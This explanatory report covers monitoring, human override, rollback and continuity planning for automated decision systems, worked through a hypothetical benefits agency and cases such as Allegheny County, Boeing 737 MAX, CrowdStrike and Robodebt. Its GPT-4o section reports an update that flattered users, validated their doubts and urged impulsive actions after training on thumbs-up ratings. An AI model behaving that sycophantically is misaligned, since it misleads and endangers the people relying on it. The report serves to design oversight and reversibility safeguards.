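| 8 or more | 20 working days | 1.8 working days | About 145 |
| 10 or more | 134 working days | 3.6 working days | About 285 |
| 12 or more | About 1,270 working days | 9.3 working days | About 745 |

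An alarm set at eight errors in 200 would sound falsely about 12 times a year. If the error rate doubled only once every three years, staff would hear about 37 false alarms for each real one and might start to ignore them, as pilots often continue with unstable approaches. A larger sample is a better solution. If the agency doubled its reviewing to 400 decisions a day and set the alarm at 16 errors, false alarms would be about as rare as with ten errors in 200, but the average delay would fall to 1.9 days.

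These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, a true rate of 4% looks like 2%, and the alarm set at ten would take an average of 134 working days to detect the doubling. The agency should therefore base the alarm level on the number of errors its reviewers normally find, which may be well below the true number. It would also need separate samples for groups such as part-time workers, because the overall rate can hide errors in their cases.

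An alarm can be false, and the chance that it signals a real fault depends partly on how common faults are. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on any given day that the error rate has doubled. An alarm set at ten errors has a 28% chance of going off if the rate has doubled and a 0.75% chance if it hasn't, so it is about 37.5 times as likely when there is a fault. Updating on the alarm with Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 3.6%. If a fault does £400,000 of harm a day, 3.6% is above the 2.5% threshold for an agency with a fallback but below the 10% threshold for an agency without one.

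Harm of £400,000 a day works out at £5,000 for each of the 80 extra wrong decisions. That is plausible if many of the claimants lose their homes, but too high if most only wait a little longer for their money. At £500 each, the extra errors would do £40,000 of harm a day, and an agency without a fallback would gain nothing by suspending the model, even if it were certain the model was faulty.

If the higher figure is right, the agency without a fallback should keep the model running after the alarm and immediately check another 200 of that day's decisions. If these also contain ten or more errors, the probability of a fault rises to about 59%, and the duty manager should suspend the model. The agency with a fallback should suspend it at the first alarm and check the second sample while the model is off.

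## When do people successfully override automated decisions?

An override avoids the delays of a suspension, but only if someone checks the affected claim and recognises the error before the letter is sent.

Suppose the benefits agency has twelve reviewers, and each can check 40 decisions a day. Together they can check 480 of the 4,000 decisions, or 12%. If they choose at random, they will see about 10 of the 80 wrong decisions, and the other 70 will go out unreviewed. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer has 12 minutes per decision. If they tried to check all 4,000, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

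Choosing claims more carefully would help a lot. If the agency knows that the model gets 8% of part-time workers' claims wrong, reviewers can check all 400 of those claims, which contain 32 errors. They would find about one more with their other 80 checks, for a total of 33. But the agency would lose the random sample that its alarm relies on. It could instead keep 200 random checks, spend the other 280 on part-time workers' claims, and still find about 26 errors.

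These totals assume that reviewers recognise every error and never spoil a correct decision. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, s the share of those that reviewers put right, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

With random selection, e is 2%. If reviewers fix half of the errors they see, they do more good than harm only if they wrongly change fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. Among part-time workers' claims, where e is 8%, that limit rises to about 4%. Better selection therefore also lets reviewers make more mistakes of their own before review does more harm than good.

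### What a reviewer needs

Besides time, a reviewer needs independent information, competence, authority and freedom from any penalty for disagreeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly defines effective overseers as people who have the power to influence the system, enough knowledge of the situation, the self-control to act autonomously and stay attentive, and the intention to do the job well. To have enough knowledge, a reviewer at the agency needs to see the payslip itself, because the model's summary of it may contain the error the reviewer is looking for.

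*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that the system is known to have got wrong, and ensuring that overrides don't harm their careers where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish. Such a measure can penalise overrides unintentionally. Suppose agreeing with the model takes 10 minutes, and an override takes 40 because the reviewer must justify it in writing. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who overrides four decisions finishes only 36 cases and misses the target of 40, while a colleague who agrees with everything finishes 48.

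People who override an automated decision sometimes face a penalty from outside their organisation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes an algorithm that many American states require doctors to consult before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. A doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that the algorithm wrongly flags cancer patients as people seeking drugs from several doctors. The company that makes the algorithm insists that the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis.

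### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had most of these advantages when their software began to show wrong scores. The county runs a hotline for reports of possible abuse or neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

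A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but a few were more than 12 points too low.

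Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had good reason for concern. The workers were worse at spotting overstated scores. Outside the highest band, they investigated reports with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones.

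The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar reports before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff who rely on it from the start might not do as well. The study is retrospective, so it cannot separate the effects of these conditions. It also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, but even a correctly calculated score can be a poor estimate of a child's risk.

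The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But the workers might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

### Automation bias

In other research, people followed advice they had the skill to reject. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms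 correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The radiologists may have done worse than the call workers partly because they had less independent information. They had only the image that the AI had supposedly assessed, whereas the call workers had heard a conversation that the tool did not use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, supports this explanation. It reports that people defer more when a system's output is harder to check independently, and that showing reasons for the output does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

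*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues from evidence of this kind that many governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard even though it does not work. Of the 41 policies it reviews, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an agency can avoid that restriction by adding an official who approves everything. Another 14 stress the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word.

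According to Green, most evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also sees a contradiction in policies that ask staff to check the predictions of an algorithm their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

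Human oversight can also shift blame from the algorithm to the people using it. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that agencies fix or abandon any algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Under this proposal, agencies would also have to publish evidence that the planned oversight works and get public approval before adopting any algorithm.

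Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that overrides work, but it does not show that they can't. Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception and accepts that how far better design could improve oversight is an open question. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process and more involved interaction, and argues that these arrangements can lead to very different outcomes. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can also still correct some of its errors. For example, a caseworker might phone an employer and learn that a payslip is out of date.

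### Deciding what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues, who cite Green's review, agree that simply adding a person to an automated process often fails. They propose first deciding what the person is there to do, then designing and regulating the whole system around that role. For example, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs to understand them but not necessarily to change them. Other people are there mainly to slow the process down, preserve a job or take the blame for decisions they could not influence.

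American rail regulations offer one model. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must give the operator enough warning to act and quick feedback on what the system has done and why. They must also allow for people's limited memory and attention. Companies must record their assumptions about how operators will perform so that they can later compare them with actual performance.

The benefits agency could do something similar. If it decides that its reviewers are there to correct errors, it should give them the original documents and the power to change a decision without a manager's approval. It could also slip claims with known errors into their work and count how many they catch. The results would provide the evidence Green wants, and managers could use them to set the number of claims per reviewer. Crootof and colleagues accept that this approach is harder to apply when the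 aim is fairness or dignity, because people disagree about what counts as success. Their examples come from railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where failures often injure or kill people and regulators can justify the expense of detailed rules.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The best field evidence for a well-designed role comes from another child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score summarised family history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Before the trial, the workers trained on examples that showed why they should not decide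 on the score alone.

The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. They did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often, yet children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching for family history, so the teams could concentrate on how a family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial had no algorithm-only group, which would have been illegal and impractical. The effect on their broader index of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The trial did not include deliberately wrong scores, so it shows that people can use discretion well but does not measure how often they catch errors.

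*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had 20 hours of training in using AI. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Both averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points in the other three.

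Warnings about particular cases can reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation based on the output of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both aids together, so it is unclear which one helped. The agency could similarly use a second model to choose claims for its reviewers, but two models trained on the same faulty records might miss the same errors.

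Specialists sometimes catch most errors without such aids. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually identified these, and made fewer errors overall with the system's help. The 6.5% figure relies on their own reports, so it may omit errors they overlooked.

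The evidence on judges is less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the first randomised trial of a risk score for pretrial release decisions. Access to the score made no clear difference, and the court followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Grimon and Mills note that the study evaluated only one judge. *Man and machine* also cites 2025 research in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, so an average may hide differences in how well people override.

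### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a skilled person with full authority may not have time to use an override. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Pilots could stop it by flipping two switches to cut power to the motor that adjusted the tail, then turning a wheel by hand.

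In October 2018 the crew of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia used the switches and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft and did not use them, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

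American regulators responded by telling crews how to use the switches, so they still relied on the override. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew flipped the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Crootof and colleagues fault Boeing for the poor interface between MCAS and the pilots, and for not requiring simulator training. Boeing recommended this training only after pilots used the wrong procedures in simulator tests.

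The grounding that followed within days protected passengers without depending on each crew's skill. American regulators kept it in place until November 2020, and by then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors. An override that usually works is not enough when a single failure is catastrophic. If crews had a 90% chance of stopping each malfunction, they would have only a 48% chance of stopping all of the first seven (0.9⁷).

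### When only suspension will do

Single-case override is enough if reviewers can examine every suspect decision before it takes effect, have the information to judge it, and can miss a few without causing serious or irreversible harm. The agency might meet these conditions if a fault affected only the 200 daily claims with a certain kind of payslip. Its reviewers can check 480 claims a day, so they could compare all 200 with the original payslips.

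If a fault made 20% of all decisions wrong, random review would reach only 96 of the day's 800 errors. Even if the reviewers chose only wrong decisions and corrected every one, 320 errors would still go out. The agency would have to suspend the model, or at least stop it from sending refusals, unless the delays would do more harm than the errors.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review their actions. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automatic fuel injector pump control, where engineers have to build in the limits in advance. They also warn that a person who merely approves a predetermined decision provides a "veneer" of oversight. Adding more such people would not make an override more reliable.

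Overrides can also show when a suspension is necessary. The agency should record the reason for each one and check daily for clusters, because several reviewers may each correct the same fault without knowing that others have done the same. If reviewers overturn ten refusals in a morning, all involving the same kind of payslip, the duty manager should stop the model from handling claims with that kind of payslip while engineers look for the cause.

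## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

After a duty manager stops a faulty model, the benefits agency can often restart the service fastest by reinstalling the previous version, but this changes only future decisions. The faulty version may already have altered case files, sent letters and left people without money. The table lists six things the agency may have to reverse, roughly from easiest to hardest.

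| What needs reversing | How the agency reverses it | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Engineers reinstall last month's version | A stored copy that still runs on the current software |
| Its settings and instructions | Staff restore the earlier thresholds or wording | A dated history of every change |
| The data pipeline, meaning the programs that collect and prepare the model's inputs | Engineers restore the earlier programs and process the affected inputs again | The original inputs, before any processing |
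| Stored state, such as case files and queues | Staff restore a saved copy or undo individual changes | The saved copy and a list of the legitimate changes made since |
| Decisions already issued | Caseworkers decide the claims again and write to the claimants | A record of which version decided each claim, and the legal power to reopen it |
| Effects on people | The agency pays arrears and compensation | Money and current contact details, though some effects are permanent |

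Reversing one of these without another can create a new fault. Suppose the new version of the model stores weekly wages, but the old version uses monthly ones. After a rollback, the old version would treat £300 a week as £300 a month, when the claimant earns about £1,300 a month, and would award too much. Engineers can prevent this by making the new version store both figures until they are sure they will not need to roll back.

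An old version can also be intact but no longer fit to use. If benefit rates rose in April, restoring the March model would underpay people. A supplier may have stopped supporting the old version, or researchers may have found a security flaw in it. The agency should check after every such change whether it could still use the previous version.

Restoring stored data can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, simulated an AI agent's edit to a text file, followed by a colleague's edit to the same file. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added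 since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss. Similarly, if the agency restored Friday's case files on Monday afternoon, it could lose the changes of address that claimants had reported that morning.

### Releasing a version so that it can be withdrawn

Engineers can make a rollback easier by releasing a new version gradually. The agency might start by sending 1% of claims, or 40 a day, to the new version and the rest to the old one. Reviewers check all 40. If errors stay below an agreed limit for a set time, engineers raise the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, and wait at each stage. If errors reach the limit, they send every claim back to the old version.

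Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 20%, and the limit is four errors in a day. The update has about a 97% chance of reaching that limit on the first day. By the end of that day, about eight people have received a wrong decision, compared with 800 if the agency had released the update to everyone. An update that left the error rate at 2% would reach the limit on fewer than one day in 100.

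Smaller faults are much harder to catch. If the update raised the error rate only to 4%, the chance of reaching the limit on the first day would be about 7.5%. A fault limited to the 200 daily claims with a certain kind of payslip would affect about two of the first 40 claims. The agency could wait longer at each stage, or choose the first claims to include every common type. Google's faulty quota check passed through a gradual release in 2025 because nothing triggered it until later.

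Engineers can also run two versions in parallel. At first, the new version receives a copy of every claim but only logs its decisions, while the old version's decisions still take effect. Staff then examine the claims on which the two disagree. If the old version decides 2% of claims wrongly and the new one 20%, they must disagree on at least 18% of claims, or 720 a day. Staff can therefore spot a bad update before it affects anyone, although the comparison cannot reveal faults in the letters or payments that follow a decision.

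When staff are satisfied with the new version, engineers direct all claims to it but leave the old one running for a while. They can then go back by redirecting the claims, without reinstalling anything. The agency pays to run both systems in the meantime.

A feature switch, or feature flag, lets engineers choose between an old and a new function within a single version of the software. They leave the old function in place and install the update with the new one off. They turn it on for test claims, then for one type of claim, then for all. If it fails, they turn it off and keep the rest of the update. Once the new function has proved reliable, they should delete the old one and its switch. Knight Capital had not deleted the old function that caused its losses.

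### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI reversed a faulty update within days because it still had the previous model. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

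By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, who seemed to like it. That test was poorly suited to finding this fault, since people often like flattery. The training had a similar weakness, because it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A slower release would have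 helped only if someone had been measuring sycophancy at each stage.

Rolling back the GPT‑4o update could not retract the answers people had already received. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the update led the model to endorse harmful ideas, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many users acted on such answers.

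### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update faster than OpenAI did, but its customers took much longer to recover. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and regularly downloads files that help it recognise new threats. These files are ordinary data, not AI models. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20. The software tried to read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike reversed the change at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

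Computers that first connected after 05:27 were safe. However, some that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* included separate repair steps for them. Staff had to carry out these steps by hand on each computer unless they could automate the process, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If a manual repair took 15 minutes, repairing a tenth of the 8.5 million affected computers would take more than 200,000 hours. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers running Falcon online was about 99% of what it had been before, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

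CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the threat files. Four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, but none of them had used the 21st input. The company has since started releasing these files in stages too, first to a small "canary" group and then to larger groups, waiting after each to gather data. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

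### Robodebt, 2015 onwards

Robodebt was harder to reverse because it produced demands for money. The Australian government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had received. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would be treated as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. This could create a debt they did not owe.

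The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, but by then hundreds of thousands of people had received wrongful demands. Repairing the damage will take much longer than the scheme lasted. The dates come from The Conversation and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

| Date | Step in the repair |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Victims file the first class action |
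| November 2020 | The government agrees to repay A$751 million in unlawful debts and to pay A$112 million in interest |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its final report |
| September 2024 | The victims' lawyers appeal against the first settlement, using the commission's findings |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves the new settlement |
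| October 2026 to March 2027 | The lawyers expect to make fixed payments |
| Mid-2028 | The lawyers expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment |

Refunds were the simplest part because the government knew how much it had collected. Compensation was harder. The first settlement added only interest, which came to less than A$100 for about half the victims, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The second also compensates people for harm, which is slow to assess person by person. The first individual payments should arrive more than eight years after the government stopped averaging.

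About 125,000 people have registered for the new Robodebt settlement, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Money cannot repair all the harm. *Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Compensation could also reduce the benefits that many victims still rely on. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Parliament passed it in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Recipients must still report changes in their savings, which can affect their benefits.

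### Undoing an AI agent's actions

An AI agent can change several systems within minutes, so researchers are trying to make its actions easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context (the information it has gathered during a task) from the outside world. Engineers can always roll back the context by deleting its later part, but they can only partly restore the outside world.

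One approach uses checkpoints, which are saved states that the agent can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, the system restores the context and files, and the agent continues with a short note about what went wrong. In tests on 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62% when it carried on after an error. Both models in the comparison completed more tasks by rewinding than by carrying on, starting again from the beginning or having another model block unsafe actions.

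The agent decides when to rewind, so an error it does not notice stays in place. The method also restores only the workspace, so it cannot undo network requests or actions on outside services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the agent's notes may also mislead it, because they can describe a state that no longer exists. For example, an agent might rely on its note that it saved a payslip, even though the rollback has removed the file.

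Restoring a checkpoint can also repeat an action. If the agency's agent sends a payment request, crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it may send the request again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several systems that address this by recording which external actions have already taken effect. After a restart, such a system can look up the result of the first request instead of sending a second.

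For actions outside the workspace, engineers can use compensating actions, which cancel the effect of earlier ones, as cancelling a flight does for booking it. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a system that logs everything an agent does. If an action fails, the system tries it again, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

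In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed to do this in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. The new system succeeded in two of three. With a more capable model, GPT-5.4, neither succeeded in any run. In two other tests with unexpected failures, the new system succeeded every time, but three runs per test are too few to say how reliable it is.

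Compensation depends on knowing which actions need it. When Perera and colleagues' system finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having no side effects. That would be wrong for an email, which has an effect that cannot be cancelled. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unknown action as irreversible, which is safer but interrupts staff more often.

They propose sorting actions by reversibility before an agent gets permission to take them. The examples here apply their classes to the benefits agency.

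| Class | Can someone undo it? | Example | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Reading a claim file | Act freely |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Editing an internal note after saving a copy | Act, then notify staff |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Booking a meeting room with a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a file | Ask every time |
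| R4 | No | Emailing a claimant's details to an employer | Never act without approval |

An action counts as R1 only if the system recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two. An agency could therefore know exactly what a file used to contain but be unable to restore it.

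Sorting the actions is harder than it looks in the table. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 software tools that agents can use, and judged 203 to have some effect. They classed 115 of these (57%) as irreversible. But when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, the new rating matched the original in only 75 cases and was usually higher where it differed. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

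Asking for permission also takes up staff time. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, an agent that handled 500 cases a day would send staff nearly 800 requests, and they might start approving them without reading them. A simpler rule, which required approval for any action that changed something, produced almost as many requests but missed 11 of 29 harmful actions that the stricter rules would have paused. The stricter rules had this advantage only because they treated web browsing as a possible way for data to leak.

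Other proposals give the person approving an action more information about whether and how it can be reversed. *POLAR* (2026) works out in advance the steps needed to reverse an action, so that staff can inspect them before approving the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. It rates drafting a document as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible, so a bank could let an agent prepare a payment but require a person to send it.

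Little of this work has been tested in everyday use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, finds that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback method. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews practices for making agents reliable, including rollback, and finds that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

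### Finding the decisions to correct

An agency can correct a faulty version's decisions only if its records show which version made each decision. These records are especially important during a gradual release, when two versions decide claims at once. Suppose a new version with a 20% error rate handles 10% of the agency's claims for five days. It makes 2,000 decisions, about 400 of them wrong, while the old version makes another 18,000. Staff cannot tell from the dates alone which claims to reopen.

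The agency's twelve reviewers can together check 480 claims a day. If each record includes the version, they need to check only the 2,000 claims, which will take just over four days. Otherwise they must check all 20,000, which takes about 42 working days.

If the inputs were stored, engineers can reduce the work further by running the 2,000 claims through the old version and sending reviewers only those where the outcome changes. If the two versions make errors independently, that leaves about 424 claims, less than a day's work. These would include about 392 of the 400 wrong decisions. Reviewers would miss the other eight because the old version gets those wrong too.

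The model's name may not be enough to identify the system behind a decision. During the last week of April 2025, a ChatGPT user could have received answers from the old GPT-4o, the new one, or the new one with revised instructions. The agency should therefore record the settings, instructions and data pipeline behind each decision as well as the model.

An agency must also be able to find the people affected. In November 2025 Services Australia sent notices about the new Robodebt settlement to eligible people by post, email, text message or online inbox. About 450,000 people had joined the class action, but only about 125,000 registered, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. Some of the rest may have been ineligible or content with their refunds, but people who have moved can easily miss a notice, and those who distrust the agency may ignore it. When an agency knows it owes somebody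 money, it should pay without waiting for an application.

*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action an agent takes to the records that justified it. If the agency's agent misread a payslip, emailed the claimant's employer and cancelled an interview, staff could use those links to trace both actions from the payslip. They could rebook the interview, but they couldn't undo the email and could only send the employer a correction.

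## How does continuity planning for automated decisions work?

When the benefits agency's model is suspended or breaks down, 4,000 claims still arrive each working day. Continuity planning means deciding in advance who or what will handle them, for how long, and how the service will return to normal. Organisations have long planned this way for fires and power cuts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the usual method in *Security and resilience — Business continuity management systems — Requirements* (2019), better known as ISO 22301. The standard defines business continuity as the capability to keep delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a predefined capacity. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft of the next edition.

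### The method in ISO 22301

Planning starts with a business impact analysis, which examines how the harm from losing a service grows over time. ISO (2019) requires an organisation to identify the activities behind each service and estimate how long they could be stopped before the effects became unacceptable. This limit is called the maximum tolerable period of disruption. The organisation then sets a shorter deadline, the recovery time objective, for resuming each activity at a minimum acceptable capacity. BSI's *Strengthening Resilience with Business Continuity Management ISO 22301* (2024), a guide from the British standards body, uses the term "minimum business continuity objective" for the lowest acceptable level of service.

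The benefits agency might set these limits:

| Activity | Claims a day | Maximum tolerable disruption | Recovery time objective | Minimum capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent new claims, from people with no other money | 400 | 1 working day | 4 hours | 400 decisions a day |
| Other new claims | 2,000 | 10 working days | 1 working day | 1,000 decisions a day |
| Renewals of existing benefits | 1,600 | 5 working days | 3 working days | 1,600 payments a day, with or without a full check |

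The same model handles all three activities, but a single limit for the model would be too slow for urgent claimants or needlessly expensive for everyone else.

ISO's *Guidelines for business impact analysis* (2021) add a recovery point objective where one applies. This is the longest period of recent data an organisation can tolerate losing. The agency might accept losing an hour of caseworkers' notes, but it should not lose the arrival date of any claim.

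The organisation next chooses a fallback that meets the limits at an acceptable cost and risk, and secures the staff, data, equipment, money and suppliers the fallback needs. ISO requires each response team to have named members and alternates with the authority to act, and preset thresholds for starting the response. The team must put life safety first. People must be able to reach the plan when they need it, so the agency should not keep its only copy on the claims system. Each plan needs a process for standing down, and the organisation must document how it will return from temporary measures to normal work.

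ISO's method protects the service, which may mean doing without a particular system. In *Statement 33*, the Australian government instead tells agencies to develop plans that keep critical systems operational during disruptions. That is sensible when a power cut threatens a sound model, but if the model itself is faulty, the agency needs a plan for paying people without it.

### Choosing a fallback

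| Fallback | Claims it could handle a day | Main advantage | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | 4,000 | Restores full volume quickly | Both versions share the fault, or the supplier is unavailable |
| Fixed rules | Perhaps 1,200 simple renewals | Staff can predict and check every result | Nobody has kept the rules up to date |
| Second supplier's model | 4,000 | Covers the loss of the first supplier | Both suppliers rely on the same cloud, or other customers switch at the same time |
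| Manual work | 1,500 | Staff can handle unusual claims and phone people | Too few people still know how |
| Deferral | None | Needs no technology | Claimants run out of money |

Rolling back to an earlier version preserves the agency's full capacity, but many failures aren't caused by the version. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents by rollback. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out chips, caused 27.2% of these and customers' mistakes another 14.1%, and an older version would rarely fix either.

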